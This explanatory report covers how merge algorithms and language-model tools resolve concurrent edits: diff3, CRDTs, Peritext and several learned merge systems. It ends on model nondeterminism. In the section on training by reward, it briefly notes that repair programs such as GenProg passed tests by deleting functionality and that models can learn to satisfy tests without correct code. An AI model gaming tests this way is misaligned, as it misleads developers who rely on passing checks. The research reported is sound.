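# Language models as mergers of concurrent edits: reliability, intent and accountability

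## What is a conflict between concurrent edits, and what do ordinary merge algorithms do with it?

Concurrent edits are changes that different authors make to the same text without having seen each other's changes. Merging combines the resulting versions into one. Programmers do this all the time because several of them usually work on the same source code, and so do co-authors of reports, news articles and research papers. Most concurrent edits fall in different places and combine without trouble, but some do not.

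Suppose Alice and Bob share a document in which one sentence contains the word "color". While Alice is offline, she deletes the whole sentence, and Bob changes "color" to "colour". When Alice reconnects, an editor built on the usual algorithms will remove the sentence but leave a stray "u" in its place. Neither of them wanted this result. Alice wanted the sentence removed, and Bob wanted it in British spelling, though he would have had little reason to change it if he had known Alice was deleting it.

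The base is the last version that both authors shared, here the document with the sentence and its American spelling. Left and right are the versions they made from it, Alice's without the sentence and Bob's with the "u". Intent is what an author meant an edit to achieve, as opposed to the characters it inserted or deleted. For example, Bob's intent when he inserted the "u" was to correct a word.

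Some people work separately by choice, not because they lost their connection. For *Upwelling*, an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, McKelvey, Jenson and colleagues (2023) interviewed professional writers and editors, several of whom disliked having colleagues watch them type. Some copied the shared document into a private file, worked there, and pasted the result back. Others switched their devices to airplane mode. A writer who works in private for a week makes a week's worth of concurrent edits that a person or a program then has to merge.

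### Comparing both versions with the base

If a line appears in left but not in right, the two versions alone can't show whether left's author added it or right's author deleted it. A three-way merge resolves this by comparing each version with the base, the version they both started from. Git, the version control system that most programmers use, stores complete snapshots of files and no record of the changes between them, so it has to work out the changes afterwards. *Merging with diff3* (2017) explains that Git does this with an algorithm called diff3, which Randy Smith wrote as a Unix utility in 1988.

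If only one of the two edited versions, left or right, differs from the base in a passage, the merge takes that version's text. If both authors made the same change, the merge keeps it. If all three versions differ, the authors changed the passage in different ways. This is a textual conflict, and a person has to resolve it.

Dinella, Mytkowicz and colleagues (2021), in *DeepMerge*, give about the smallest example possible. The base is a program of one line, `y = 42;`. Left's author adds `x = 1;` above it and right's author adds `z = 43;` below it. Each addition has its own place relative to the line they share, so the merge goes through:

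```
x = 1;
y = 42;
z = 43;
```

Now let right's author put the new line above `y = 42;` instead. Both additions fall in the same gap, in front of the same line, and the comparison gives no ground for putting one before the other. Diff3 writes both into the file, between markers:

```
<<<<<<< left
x = 1;
||||||| base
=======
z = 43;
>>>>>>> right
y = 42;
```

Left's text comes first and right's comes last. The base's text for that passage, which is empty in this case, goes between them after the row of vertical bars. (Git omits the base by default.) A programmer would see that the order of these two lines makes no difference to the program, and would keep both. Diff3 can't detect this because it compares lines only as strings of characters, and whether two lines can be safely swapped depends on the rules of the programming language.

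Longer files need an extra step, because the algorithm must first match up the lines of the three versions. Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, in *A Formal Investigation of Diff3* (2007), work through a file with lines numbered 1 to 6. The left version moves lines 4 and 5 ahead of 2, giving 1, 4, 5, 2, 3, 6. The right version moves line 3 after 5, giving 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 6. Diff3 finds the longest series of lines that the base and left have in the same order, which is 1, 2, 3, 6. For the base and right it finds 1, 2, 4, 5, 6. Lines 1, 2 and 6 are in both series, so the algorithm treats them as fixed points and compares what lies between them. Between 1 and 2, left has lines 4 and 5 while the base and right have nothing, so the merge inserts 4 and 5. Between 2 and 6, left has 3, the base has 3, 4, 5, and right has 4, 5, 3. All three differ, so diff3 marks that stretch as a conflict.

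Resolving the conflict by picking the right-hand version's text produces 1, 4, 5, 2, 4, 5, 3, 6, with lines 4 and 5 in the file twice. Diff3 represents a moved line as an insertion in one place and a deletion in another, and by the time a person sees the conflict, diff3 has already applied the insertion as a clean change.

Diff3 can report a conflict even when two authors edit opposite ends of a file. Users of version control tend to trust that such edits will merge, but when Khanna and colleagues tried to prove this, they found that the obvious formulations are false. Suppose the base consists of the same pair of lines repeated many times. Left's author adds one more pair at the top, and right's author replaces the last pair with something else. An extra pair at the top looks exactly like an extra pair at the bottom, so diff3 may place the addition at the bottom and report a conflict, however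 long the untouched stretch between the edits. Khanna and colleagues did prove that the merge has no conflict and only one possible result if the untouched stretch contains a line that occurs exactly once in each of the three versions, with all of left's edits on one side of it and all of right's on the other. Most source files contain such lines, for example procedure headers, which partly explains why programmers trust the tool. The guarantee does not extend to files in which each author has changed several regions.

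Drawing on earlier studies, Dinella and colleagues report that merges stop at a conflict 10% to 20% of the time in most collaborative projects, and up to half the time in several large ones.

The base also helps the person who has to resolve the conflict. *git-merge documentation*, a 2008 patch to git's manual, gives an example in which one author writes that conflict resolution is hard and proposes going shopping, while the other writes that git makes it easy. The base shows that the original line stated only that conflict resolution is hard. A person still has to make the small inference about intent, that the first author gave in to this statement and the second contradicted it.

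### Merging keystroke by keystroke

Git merges whole versions when a user tells it to, while editors such as Google Docs continuously merge small operations, like inserting or deleting a character. A programmer can tolerate a file full of conflict markers for an hour, but two people typing into the same paragraph cannot work if the editor stops at every conflict, so these editors' algorithms always produce a result.

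Operational transformation is the older of the two main approaches. Singh (2018) illustrates the problem it addresses with a document containing the letters abcd. Alice inserts a "y" at position 0, so she has yabcd. At the same moment Bob inserts an "x" at position 2, so he has abxcd. Each program then sends its operation to the other. If Alice's program carried out "insert x at position 2" literally, she would get yaxbcd, while Bob, after receiving the "y", would have yabxcd. Their copies would differ, and every later operation would widen the difference. Alice's program therefore transforms the incoming operation before applying it. Because her insertion moved the original letters one place to the right, position 2 becomes position 3, and both copies read yabxcd.

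A CRDT (conflict-free replicated data type) is a data structure whose copies can merge each other's changes without a central server and still end up the same. CRDTs for text avoid shifting positions. Each character typically has a permanent identifier, and an insertion uses that identifier to refer to its neighbour. Bob's operation becomes "put x after this particular b", which still works if the "b" has moved. When two people insert at the same point, a fixed rule breaks the tie. According to *Practical Intro to Operational Transformation*, CRDTs came into collaborative editing from research on databases and distributed systems around 2006, after more than a decade of work on operational transformation. Google Docs uses operational transformation, and a cloud service keeps a single timeline of edits. CRDTs suit people who work offline, or on separate branches, for long periods.

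Both approaches aim at convergence, the guarantee that all copies of a document end up identical once all edits have reached them. For a CRDT, this requires the merge to obey certain algebraic laws, chiefly that the order in which edits arrive does not affect the result. Proofs of convergence are easy to get wrong. Convergence also does not guarantee a document that anybody wanted, since even an algorithm that emptied every copy after each edit would converge.

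The stray "u" is the result of convergence working as designed. Bob's operation inserts a "u" after the second "o" of "color". Alice's operations delete each character of the sentence on her copy, which doesn't yet include Bob's "u". Merging the two sets of operations therefore removes every character of the old sentence but keeps the "u". Alice and Bob now both see a lone "u", so their copies agree. The editor recorded their edits as changes to individual characters, although each of them meant to change the sentence.

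Git handles the same case differently. The base has the line with "color", left deletes that line, and right changes "color" to "colour". Because all three versions differ, git reports a conflict and leaves the choice to a person, which the algorithms behind collaborative editors never do. In this example, that is plainly better than leaving a stray letter. But git also reports unnecessary conflicts, more often in prose than in code, because it compares whole lines and many text files store a paragraph as one line. If two authors correct different words in the same paragraph, git reports a conflict even though a character-by-character merge would have combined their edits correctly.

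### Rules for what an author probably meant

The most careful attempt to make the algorithm respect intent as well as converge concerns formatting. Ink & Switch developed a CRDT called Peritext for rich text (text with features such as bold type, links and comments). Before designing it, the researchers wrote down what a merge should produce in a series of small cases, all starting from the sentence "The fox jumped."

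Alice and Bob are both editing the sentence "The fox jumped". If Alice inserts "quick" before "fox" while Bob adds "over the dog" at the end, both insertions should stay where they were relative to the words around them. Existing algorithms for plain text already manage that. If Alice makes the whole sentence bold while Bob inserts "brown", applying the operations literally leaves "brown" in ordinary type, because Alice never made it bold. Peritext assumes that she wanted the whole sentence bold and did not know the word was coming, so it applies formatting to everything between two characters, including text that arrives later. If Alice makes "The fox" bold and Bob makes "fox jumped" bold, the whole sentence becomes bold. If one of them uses italics instead, "fox" becomes both bold and italic, because the two styles can coexist. Comments can overlap in the same way.

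Two highlight colours cannot both apply to the same word. If Alice highlights "The fox" in red and Bob highlights "fox jumped" in blue, they conflict on "fox". The designers rejected dropping one author's highlighting entirely, since only one word is in dispute. They also rejected blending the colours, because neither author chose the blend. Instead, they pick one of the two colours arbitrarily for the disputed word, using a method that gives the same result in every copy. They add that editing software could mark the word and ask a person to look at it, a compromise between merging automatically and stopping the merge, as git does. The same problem arises with bold type when one author turns it on for a word and the other turns it off.

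Each type of formatting needs its own rules of this kind, and the rules are based on observed habits as much as on logic. In Microsoft Word, Google Docs and Apple Pages, text typed at the end of a bold passage becomes bold, but text typed at the end of a link falls outside the link. Ink & Switch took such consistent behavior as evidence of what users expect.

Without explicit rules, a merge can produce results that neither author wanted. Markdown, a plain-text notation, marks bold with a pair of asterisks on each side. Suppose one author writes `**The fox** jumped.` and the other writes `The **fox jumped.**`. A plain-text CRDT keeps all the asterisks and yields `**The **fox** jumped.**`. The second pair closes the bold passage that the first pair opened, so "fox", the only word both authors made bold, appears in ordinary type. If one author makes "jumped" bold and the other makes it italic,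 a representation that stores each stretch of formatted text as a separate object duplicates the word, and the merged sentence ends with "jumped.jumped."

Peritext gets these cases right, which shows how much explicit rules can do when an edit has few possible aims. Someone who makes a word bold almost certainly wants it bold, but someone who deletes a sentence may think it false, badly placed or too long, and no comparable list of rules exists for deletions. As an example of what an algorithm cannot do, the Peritext paper describes a television script in which one writer's changes to an episode may require changes to the plot of later ones.

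### Conflicts of meaning

The television script differs from the stray "u" because the edits that clash need not touch the same passage. Ink & Switch's *Upwelling* distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Syntactic conflicts, which this report calls textual conflicts, are apparent from the text itself, as when two writers replace the same word with different words, or one edits a sentence that the other deletes. In a semantic conflict, each edit is correct alone but the combination is wrong. In the essay's example, one author changes a term throughout a document while a co-author, in a separate draft, writes a new section that uses the old term. Because the edits don't overlap, Git and a CRDT both merge them without reporting a conflict, and the finished document uses two names for the same thing.

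The same problem occurs in program code, where it is easier to check because code can be run. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) describes a procedure for tidying text that calls another procedure twice to normalise spaces, although one call would be enough. Two programmers independently notice the redundancy, and each removes a different call. Each programmer's version still works, but the merged version contains neither call and no longer normalises spaces, although both programmers wanted it to. A test for this behaviour passes on each programmer's version and fails on the merged one.

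Textual and semantic conflicts can therefore each occur without the other. The two lines `x = 1;` and `z = 43;` produce a textual conflict although they are compatible, while the two deletions merge cleanly despite conflicting in meaning. A merge tool that reports no conflict has established only that the edits don't conflict as text. An author who assumes the merge is therefore correct will sometimes be wrong, and will have no conflict marker to show where the problem is. Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*, count a clean merge as correct only if the program still behaves as its developers intended. They point out that repairing a defect from an incorrect merge takes even more work than resolving a conflict by hand.

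Tests help find semantic conflicts in code, but only in behaviour that a person or tool has written tests for. Prose has no equivalent, so the only way to check whether a report's terms agree is for someone to read it.

### Why people proposed a language model

A language model is a program that calculates what is likely to come next in a piece of text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing and code, and by predicting repeatedly it can write whole passages in response to an instruction. The instruction can include the base, left and right, and a request to combine them.

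Language models are attractive here because the methods described so far work on characters, lines or formatting marks, while the failures concern words, sentences and the purpose of a program. A programmer could write a special rule for the stray "u", for example that an edit inside a deleted sentence disappears with it. But if Bob had rewritten the sentence to fix the fault that made Alice delete it, the same rule would discard the better text. A language model doesn't need a rule for each case, and it can write words that occur in neither version, as a human editor might. When two authors add the same sentence in different places, an ordinary merge keeps both copies. Developers of collaborative editors have tried language models on such documents and often got back a text with only one copy.

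The idea of learning merges from examples is somewhat older than the current models. In 2021, Dinella and colleagues treated merging as a kind of translation, with the three versions as the input and the resolved text as the output. In about 80% of the resolutions they collected, programmers had only selected and rearranged lines from the conflict, which suggested that there were patterns to learn. Ink & Switch were more reserved about prose. In 2023 they thought that AI tools might one day detect semantic conflicts and perhaps even resolve them, and meanwhile they built their editor around drafts that people review.

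The case against the idea starts with the fact that the three versions record what each author changed but, except by accident, not why. If Alice cut the sentence because it was untrue, Bob's British spelling no longer matters, but if she was moving its content to another chapter, the spelling should follow it there. Until that other chapter exists, her version looks the same in both cases, so a model reading it has to guess her reason.

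## How does a language model produce a merge?

A language model that merges code usually works inside an ordinary program. The program prepares the prompt, the model writes a replacement for the conflicting passage, and the program inserts the replacement into the file and checks the result. ConflictAgent works this way for Java. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) describes its steps and uses it to test one model from OpenAI and one from Google.

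### One conflict, step by step

Suppose an online shop's program has an `Order` class with a method that computes what the customer pays. In the base, the total is the price times the number of items. Left's author adds a 10% discount and right's author adds the cost of shipping, both by changing the same line.

ConflictAgent first runs git's own merge on the three complete files, which produces a file with conflict markers:

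```
double total() {
<<<<<<< left
    return price * count * 0.9;
||||||| base
    return price * count;
=======
    return price * count + shipping;
>>>>>>> right
}
```

The right version also declares `shipping` at the top of the class. The left version changes nothing there, so git merged that line without a conflict. This step needs all three versions in full. Shen could rebuild 93 of the 106 Java conflicts in ConflictBench, the collection used for the test.

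A file can contain several conflicts, so ConflictAgent next finds the one under test by comparing its text with ConflictBench's copy. If the file is short, ConflictAgent puts all of it in the prompt. From a longer file, it includes only a window: the package line, the imports, an outline of the types, and the smallest complete pair of braces around the conflict, which here is the method `total`. The model would not receive a method a thousand lines further down that prints "10% off everything, delivery included" on the order confirmation, even though that text would settle whether the discount covers shipping.

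The prompt asks the model to replace only the marked region. The model does this one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Dinella and colleagues wrote merging down in this form in 2021. The probability of a merged text M, made up of the pieces m1, m2, m3 and so on, is a product in which each piece depends on the three versions and on everything written so far:

```
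P(M | base, left, right) = P(m1 | base, left, right)
                         × P(m2 | m1, base, left, right)
                         × P(m3 | m1, m2, base, left, right) × ...
```

Suppose the model's first answer is the whole method, although the prompt asked for the marked region only. ConflictAgent splices it into the full file in place of the conflict:

```
double total() {
double total() {
    return price * count * 0.9 + shipping;
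}
}
```

ConflictAgent then mechanically checks the file for leftover conflict markers, syntax errors (using a Java parser called javalang) and duplicate declarations. The parser fails here because Java does not allow one method inside another. (The duplicate check catches a similar mistake, in which the answer repeats a neighbouring method. The resulting file can parse but define that method twice.) ConflictAgent adds the error message to the prompt and asks again. Shen ran both models at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most likely next token, so an unchanged prompt would mostly have produced the same answer. This time the model returns one line, `return price * count * 0.9 + shipping;`, and the file passes.

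ConflictAgent retries up to four times and is then designed to abstain, leaving the conflict to people. In Shen's test, however, answers that still failed the checks after the last retry were graded like the others. There were five of these among the 132 graded answers. Three did not parse, and two had duplicate declarations. A language model acting as judge accepted four of the five as good matches for the developers' own merge. Shen concludes that a parser should check syntax.

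A merge can pass these checks and still be wrong. The line `return (price * count + shipping) * 0.9;` passes, but it applies the discount to shipping as well. For three items at 20 each with 5 for shipping, the first version charges 59 and this one charges 58.50. A merge that discarded both edits and restored `return price * count;` would also pass. So would a merge that added `postage`, an undeclared name, because javalang checks only the file's grammar and does not compile it. If the file still contains other unresolved conflicts, javalang cannot parse it, and the only remaining check is the search for leftover markers.

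Commercial tools run a similar loop with stronger checks. According to GitHub's *Fix merge conflicts in three clicks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), a user presses a button, and the agent resolves the conflicts, checks that the project still builds and passes its tests, and pushes the result to the shared repository. In September 2026 Visual Studio Code (2026) previewed a feature that works through conflicts, failed checks and reviewers' comments until a proposed change is ready to merge. A build would fail on `postage`, but distinguishing 59 from 58.50 would require a test with both a discount and a shipping cost, and whoever wrote that test would already have had to decide which total was right.

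### Choosing what to show the model

The order confirmation message is an invented example, but windows also miss relevant code in real projects. *Rover* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel. One version of a file adds a parameter called `idmap` to a function, and 99 lines further down it uses `idmap` to work out a file's group. If a merge drops the parameter, the later code refers to an `idmap` that no longer exists, whether or not git reported a conflict there. A window of a few lines around the first change does not include the second. Widening the window uses up space in the prompt, and *Rover* cites an earlier benchmark in which more of the surrounding text did not reliably improve the merges. Even a window that covers a whole file leaves out definitions in other files.

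Their system, Rover, selects the context by program analysis. For each edited version, it builds a graph whose nodes are definitions and statements, with links showing which depend on which, including across files. It then marks the nodes that the conflicts and other changes touch. Conflicts and changes that the graph connects form a cluster, and the model receives each conflict together with its cluster. In the `Order` example, this would include the declaration of `shipping`, since right's version of `total` uses it. It would probably not include the promise about delivery, because no calculation depends on the wording of a message.

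An AI agent that does its own search of the project might find that message, for instance by looking for the word "delivery". Zhang and colleagues object that such a search can take a different route each time and may miss relevant code. When the merge is wrong, it is also hard to tell whether the model lacked the right context or reasoned badly from it. With a fixed analysis, a person can at least inspect the context the model was given.

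### From selecting lines to writing text

Earlier systems gave the model much less freedom, which was reasonable because most merges only reuse existing lines. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (Campos Junior and Murta, 2026) cites a large study in which developers usually took one version whole or kept both, one after the other. In 9% of cases they mixed lines from both, and in 13% they wrote new code.

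DeepMerge, which Dinella and colleagues built for JavaScript, can only copy lines. It uses a pointer network, a neural network whose output is a series of references to its input. For the conflict between `x = 1;` and `z = 43;`, a correct output would be "line 1 of left, line 1 of right, stop". Such a system can never misspell a variable or invent a function, but it also can't resolve the conflict in `Order`, because neither version contains the line that combines the discount with the shipping cost. It could output left's line, right's line or both. If it output both, the method would have two return statements, and the second would never run.

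Some of the same researchers then moved from lines to tokens. Their next system was MergeBERT, which Svyatkovskiy, Mytkowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Program Merge Conflict Resolution via Neural Transformers*, describe. It starts by running diff3 again inside the conflict, this time comparing tokens. All three versions of the line in `Order` begin with `return price * count` and end with a semicolon, so the conflict shrinks to the gap between them. Left has `* 0.9` there, right has `+ shipping`, and the base has nothing. The model then only has to classify the conflict, by choosing one of nine patterns for filling the gap. Five of them give different results here:

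| Pattern | Merged line | Total for 3 items at 20, shipping 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | `return price * count * 0.9;` | 54.00 |
| Right | `return price * count + shipping;` | 65.00 |
| Base | `return price * count;` | 60.00 |
| Left, then right | `return price * count * 0.9 + shipping;` | 59.00 |
| Right, then left | `return price * count + shipping * 0.9;` | 64.50 |

The other four patterns take left, right or either combination of the two and remove any tokens that also occur in the base. The base has no tokens in this gap, so these patterns add no new results. The correct line can now be produced, as can an unwanted one that discounts only the shipping. A line that discounts the whole order still can't be, because it needs an opening parenthesis before `price`, which is outside the gap.

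Svyatkovskiy and colleagues found that 74% of the resolutions at this level were either left's or right's tokens, and another 23% were one followed by the other. The base alone accounted for 0.4% and the last four patterns for 1.8%. The selection of the data may have contributed to this nearly complete coverage. In *Program Merge*, an ACM Queue interview, the researchers say they built a model without the merges in which developers had introduced new tokens.

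The researchers also described in the interview what these systems learned to imitate. They had wanted to define a correct merge as one that contained every change either side made to the program's behaviour, and no others. But they found that in perhaps 70% of the merges in their data, developers had kept one side and dropped the other. Sometimes the dropped edit was out of date, and in other cases they suspected that a senior developer's change had displaced a junior colleague's. They removed such merges from the training data where they could, and for the rest they treated whatever the developers had committed as the right answer.

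Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Merge Conflict Resolution*, argued that choosing among fixed patterns was the wrong approach. In one of their examples, the developers merged a function's parameter list by taking the first parameter from left, the second from right and the third from left, and none of the nine patterns can alternate like that. In another, left's author and right's author had each added a different argument to a function call. The developers kept left's argument but replaced right's, `product.getGraceOnDueDate()`, with `product.getGraceOnArrearsAgeing()`, a name that appears nowhere in the conflict. Dong and colleagues also criticised MergeBERT for treating several gaps in the same line as independent, though this matters less in practice because only 5% of the conflicts in MergeBERT's data had more than one gap.

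MergeGen writes the merged text token by token. It starts from CodeT5, a model already trained on code, and trains it further on merges. Special markers in the input show where each conflict begins and ends, and separators divide the tokens of the left, base and right versions, so the model need not line them up itself. MergeGen can in principle produce any merge, including the discount on the whole order. It can also write a function name that does not exist, which a system that copies lines cannot do.

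Gmerge worked without training on merges. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) describes it as a wrapper around GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its prompt contained conflicts with their solutions, for example from Microsoft's Edge browser, followed by the conflict to solve. Everything had to fit into 2,048 tokens, which left room for only a few short examples. Gmerge could also attempt semantic conflicts. For example, if one side renames a function and the other adds a call to it under the old name, there may be no conflicting lines to choose between, so the tool has to write the repair.

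Like Gmerge and MergeGen, ConflictAgent generates code freely, so it needs a parser to check its output. *EditFusion Resolving Code Merge Conflicts via Edit Selection* (2025) returns to selection, now of individual edits, on the grounds that generated code can be subtly wrong and that people find it hard to see how a model reached its answer.

### Training a model by reward

MergeGen learned by imitation, through training that raised the probability of the exact text developers had committed. Schesch and Ernst instead trained LLMergeJ by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They used 3,424 Java conflicts from 67 projects. They prompt the model to consider what both sides are trying to achieve, and to return the conflict unchanged if it is unsure or the intent is ambiguous.

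Each answer earns a reward with three parts. It gets 1 point if it contains a marked passage of reasoning before the solution and 1 point if the solution is in a correctly formatted code block. The third part depends on the resolution:

- 1.0 if the text is identical to the developers' merge
- 0.5 if it is identical apart from comments and spacing
- 0.1 if the model left the conflict in place
- 0 for anything else

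The model writes 16 answers to each conflict. Unlike ConflictAgent, this needs a high temperature, here 0.9, because otherwise the answers would hardly differ. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of its group. If the rewards are r1 to rG, the advantage of answer i is

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r1, ..., rG)) / std(r1, ..., rG)
```

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update stops the training from rewarding any change of more than about 20% in an answer's probability, so that one lucky answer can't alter the model too much.

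Suppose the shop's developers committed `return price * count * 0.9 + shipping;`. Suppose also that all four answers in a group contain reasoning and correct formatting, so each starts with 2 points. The mean reward is 2.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.39.

| Answer | Resolution reward | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' line exactly | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1.52 |
| The same line with a comment added | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.25 |
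| The conflict left in place | 0.1 | 2.1 | −0.76 |
| `return (price * count + shipping) * 0.9;` | 0 | 2.0 | −1.02 |

The first 2 points don't affect the advantages, because every answer has them. They matter early in training, when some answers still lack the reasoning or the code block. The line `return shipping + price * count * 0.9;` would earn 0 even though it computes the same total as the developers' line, because the comparison ignores only comments and spacing.

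Schesch and Ernst give two reasons for preferring this to imitation. The first is that a committed merge contains no record of how the developers arrived at it, so a model trained to copy it learns only the final text. With GRPO, the reasoning is part of the answer and becomes more likely when it leads to a good result. (The point for reasoning itself requires only that there is some.)

Their second reason is that developers are unpredictable. Someone resolving a conflict may also tidy up the code, and two people may resolve similar conflicts with different code that does the same thing. Imitation pushes the model to reproduce these choices, although nothing in the conflict indicates them. Under GRPO, a conflict like this usually produces a group in which no answer matches the developer's. If 12 of the 16 answers attempt a resolution and earn 0, and the other four leave the conflict in place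 and earn 0.1, the mean resolution reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043. This gives the four an advantage of +1.73 and the twelve −0.58. Dividing by such a small standard deviation turns a reward of 0.1 into a stronger push than the exact match received in the earlier group of four. The model learns to leave such conflicts unresolved, which also affects how cautious it becomes.

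GRPO avoids teaching the model an arbitrary choice, but doesn't teach it that several choices are acceptable. Some of those 12 attempts may have been good merges that differed from the developers' version, and the training makes them less likely along with the bad ones.

Schesch and Ernst also trained a model by imitation on the same conflicts. They tried 24 settings and kept the one that did best on the test data itself, which favoured imitation, but the model still matched the developers only about three quarters as often as LLMergeJ. The comparison is imperfect because LLMergeJ began as a version of DeepSeek-R1 that already wrote out its reasoning, while the other model began as the newer Qwen3. But before this training both matched the developers in fewer than a fifth of cases, with Qwen3 slightly ahead, so LLMergeJ's lead did not come from starting out better at this task.

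A reward for passing the project's tests would have credited `return shipping + price * count * 0.9;`. Schesch and Ernst decided against it because models can learn to satisfy tests without writing correct code. They cite GenProg, an early program for repairing software automatically, whose patches often passed the tests by deleting functionality. Matching the developers' text is harder to fake, but a reward based on it gives the model nothing for a correct merge written differently.

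### Searching instead of generating

A program can also search for a merge without a language model or any training. One such program is SBCR, which Campos Junior and Murta compared with MergeGen. It treats every ordered selection of lines from left and right as a possible merge and looks for the one with the best score. Lines from the same version must keep their order, which still allows 98.6% of the merges in which developers had combined existing lines. The number of possible merges grows quickly, from 33 with two different lines on each side to 245 with three, counting the empty merge.

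SBCR therefore doesn't try them all. It starts from a random selection, makes small changes (adding a line, removing one or swapping two), and moves towards selections with higher scores. When it stops making progress, it starts again from another random selection, and it returns the best one it has found. A candidate's score is the average of its textual similarity to left and to right. The score is a rough guide to the quality of the merge, with a correlation of 0.64, but computing it requires neither the developers' merge nor knowledge of the programming language.

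SBCR only rearranges lines, so it fails on `Order` for the same reason as DeepMerge. Its score causes another problem, which Campos Junior and Murta show with a conflict from the Chronicle-Map project. One author deleted a method used for testing. The other kept it and added a line after it, `@Override`. The developers kept only the new line, which applies both edits, and MergeGen did the same. SBCR kept almost everything from the longer version. Its score compares the candidate with the left and right versions but not with the base, so SBCR cannot detect that one author deleted the method.

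MergeGen came closer to the developers' merges overall, but it sometimes failed in ways that a search over whole lines avoids. Campos Junior and Murta examined 50 conflicts in which SBCR had the largest lead. MergeGen returned nothing in 16 of them and an incomplete answer in seven, and another seven involved text that was not in English. Because of hardware limits, they capped MergeGen's answers at 100 tokens, half of what its designers had allowed, and this cap may have cut off some of the incomplete answers. They recommend combining the two methods. For example, a program could let the model answer first and use the search if the answer is cut off.

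## Can a language model take the place of the merge algorithm?

A tool like ConflictAgent merges on one computer, and everyone else gets the finished file through git. Without a central server, every copy of a document does its own merging, and edits reach the copies in different orders and sometimes more than once. CRDTs converge anyway because their merge obeys three laws. If m(a, b) is the result of merging copies a and b, then, as Gillespie (2026), in *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging*, states them:

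```
m(a, b) = m(b, a)                   commutativity
m(m(a, b), c) = m(a, m(b, c))       associativity
m(a, a) = a                         idempotence
```

Commutativity means the order of the two sides doesn't matter. Associativity means the grouping of merges doesn't matter, so adding C to the merge of A and B gives the same text as adding A to the merge of B and C. Idempotence means merging a copy with itself changes nothing. *The CRDT Dictionary* (2025) points out that these properties make it harmless to receive the same state twice, so a computer that loses its connection halfway can send everything again.

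Taking the larger of two numbers obeys all three laws, but taking their average is only commutative and idempotent, not associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 8 gives 4, while averaging 0 with 8 and then the result with the other 0 gives 2. A merge can therefore depend on the grouping even when nothing about it is random. Gillespie studies the merging of neural networks' weights, where averaging is a standard method. Of the 26 methods tested, only one was associative, and it was not idempotent.

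Git's merge isn't associative either, even without a conflict. The website of Pijul, a version control system that stores changes instead of snapshots, gives an example where Alice and Bob start from a file with two lines, A and B. Alice adds a line G at the top, and then another A and B above the G. Bob adds X between the original A and B.

```
base                 A B
Alice, first change  G A B
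Alice, both changes  A B G A B
Bob                  A X B
```

If Bob merges Alice's changes one at a time, he gets A B G A X B, with his X still between the original lines. If he merges both at once, git matches his A and B with the new pair at the top and produces A X B G A B. This difference is tolerable in git because one person makes the merge and commits it, and the others download the result without redoing the merge.

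### Three authors and one sentence

Suppose a guide to an old house contains the sentence "The walls are a dull color." Three people edit it offline:

- Alice deletes the sentence.
- Bob changes "color" to "colour".
- Carol changes it to "The walls were a dull color until 2019."

A language model merges the authors' versions two at a time, comparing each pair with the original. If it behaves sensibly, it leaves out a sentence when one author has deleted it and the other has only corrected its spelling. It keeps the sentence when the other author has changed what it asserts, because the new version may have fixed whatever was wrong with it.

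| Merged first | Result | Added last | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | no sentence | Carol | The walls were a dull color until 2019. |
| Bob and Carol | The walls were a dull colour until 2019. | Alice | The walls were a dull colour until 2019. |
| Alice and Carol | The walls were a dull color until 2019. | Bob | The walls were a dull colour until 2019. |

Each step in the table is one a careful editor might take. But if Alice's computer receives Bob's edit first and Bob's computer receives Carol's first, their copies end up with different spellings. Alice's copy lost Bob's correction along with the sentence, and Carol's version restored the sentence without the correction. Every computer has now received all the edits, so the copies will stay different. Both sentences also read well, which makes the difference harder to notice than a stray "u".

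### Temperature zero

In December 2024, developers discussed online whether language models could do the merging in collaborative editors. Joseph Gentle, who co-designed the text-merging algorithm Eg-walker (Gentle and Kleppmann, 2025), objected that CRDTs work because the same computation gives the same result on any two machines, and that a language model can't guarantee this. Others replied that a model at temperature 0 is predictable.

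In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

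The cause lies in how computers add. A machine that keeps only three significant digits computes 1230 + 4 as 1230, because it has to round 1234, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. On a real chip, the order of addition can also change the result, but by much less. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chip splits up the model's many sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The small differences carry through the model's layers and can change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely. The model then continues from a different text, so the wording of a merge can depend on how busy the server is.

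One participant in the discussion suggested a fixed random seed and, if necessary, a single processor core. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed removes the randomness of sampling but not the effects of batching. Running the model alone and locally helps, because the same calculation with the same batch size normally repeats exactly. But Alice and Bob have different machines, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different chip or software version may give a different result.

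Engineers can make the order of the additions independent of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. This method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) still found the problem when it compared a small model's answers to school maths problems when run alone and in a batch of 32. At temperature 0, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere. Training the model to prefer its first choice more clearly reduced this to 38.1% but made its answers less accurate.

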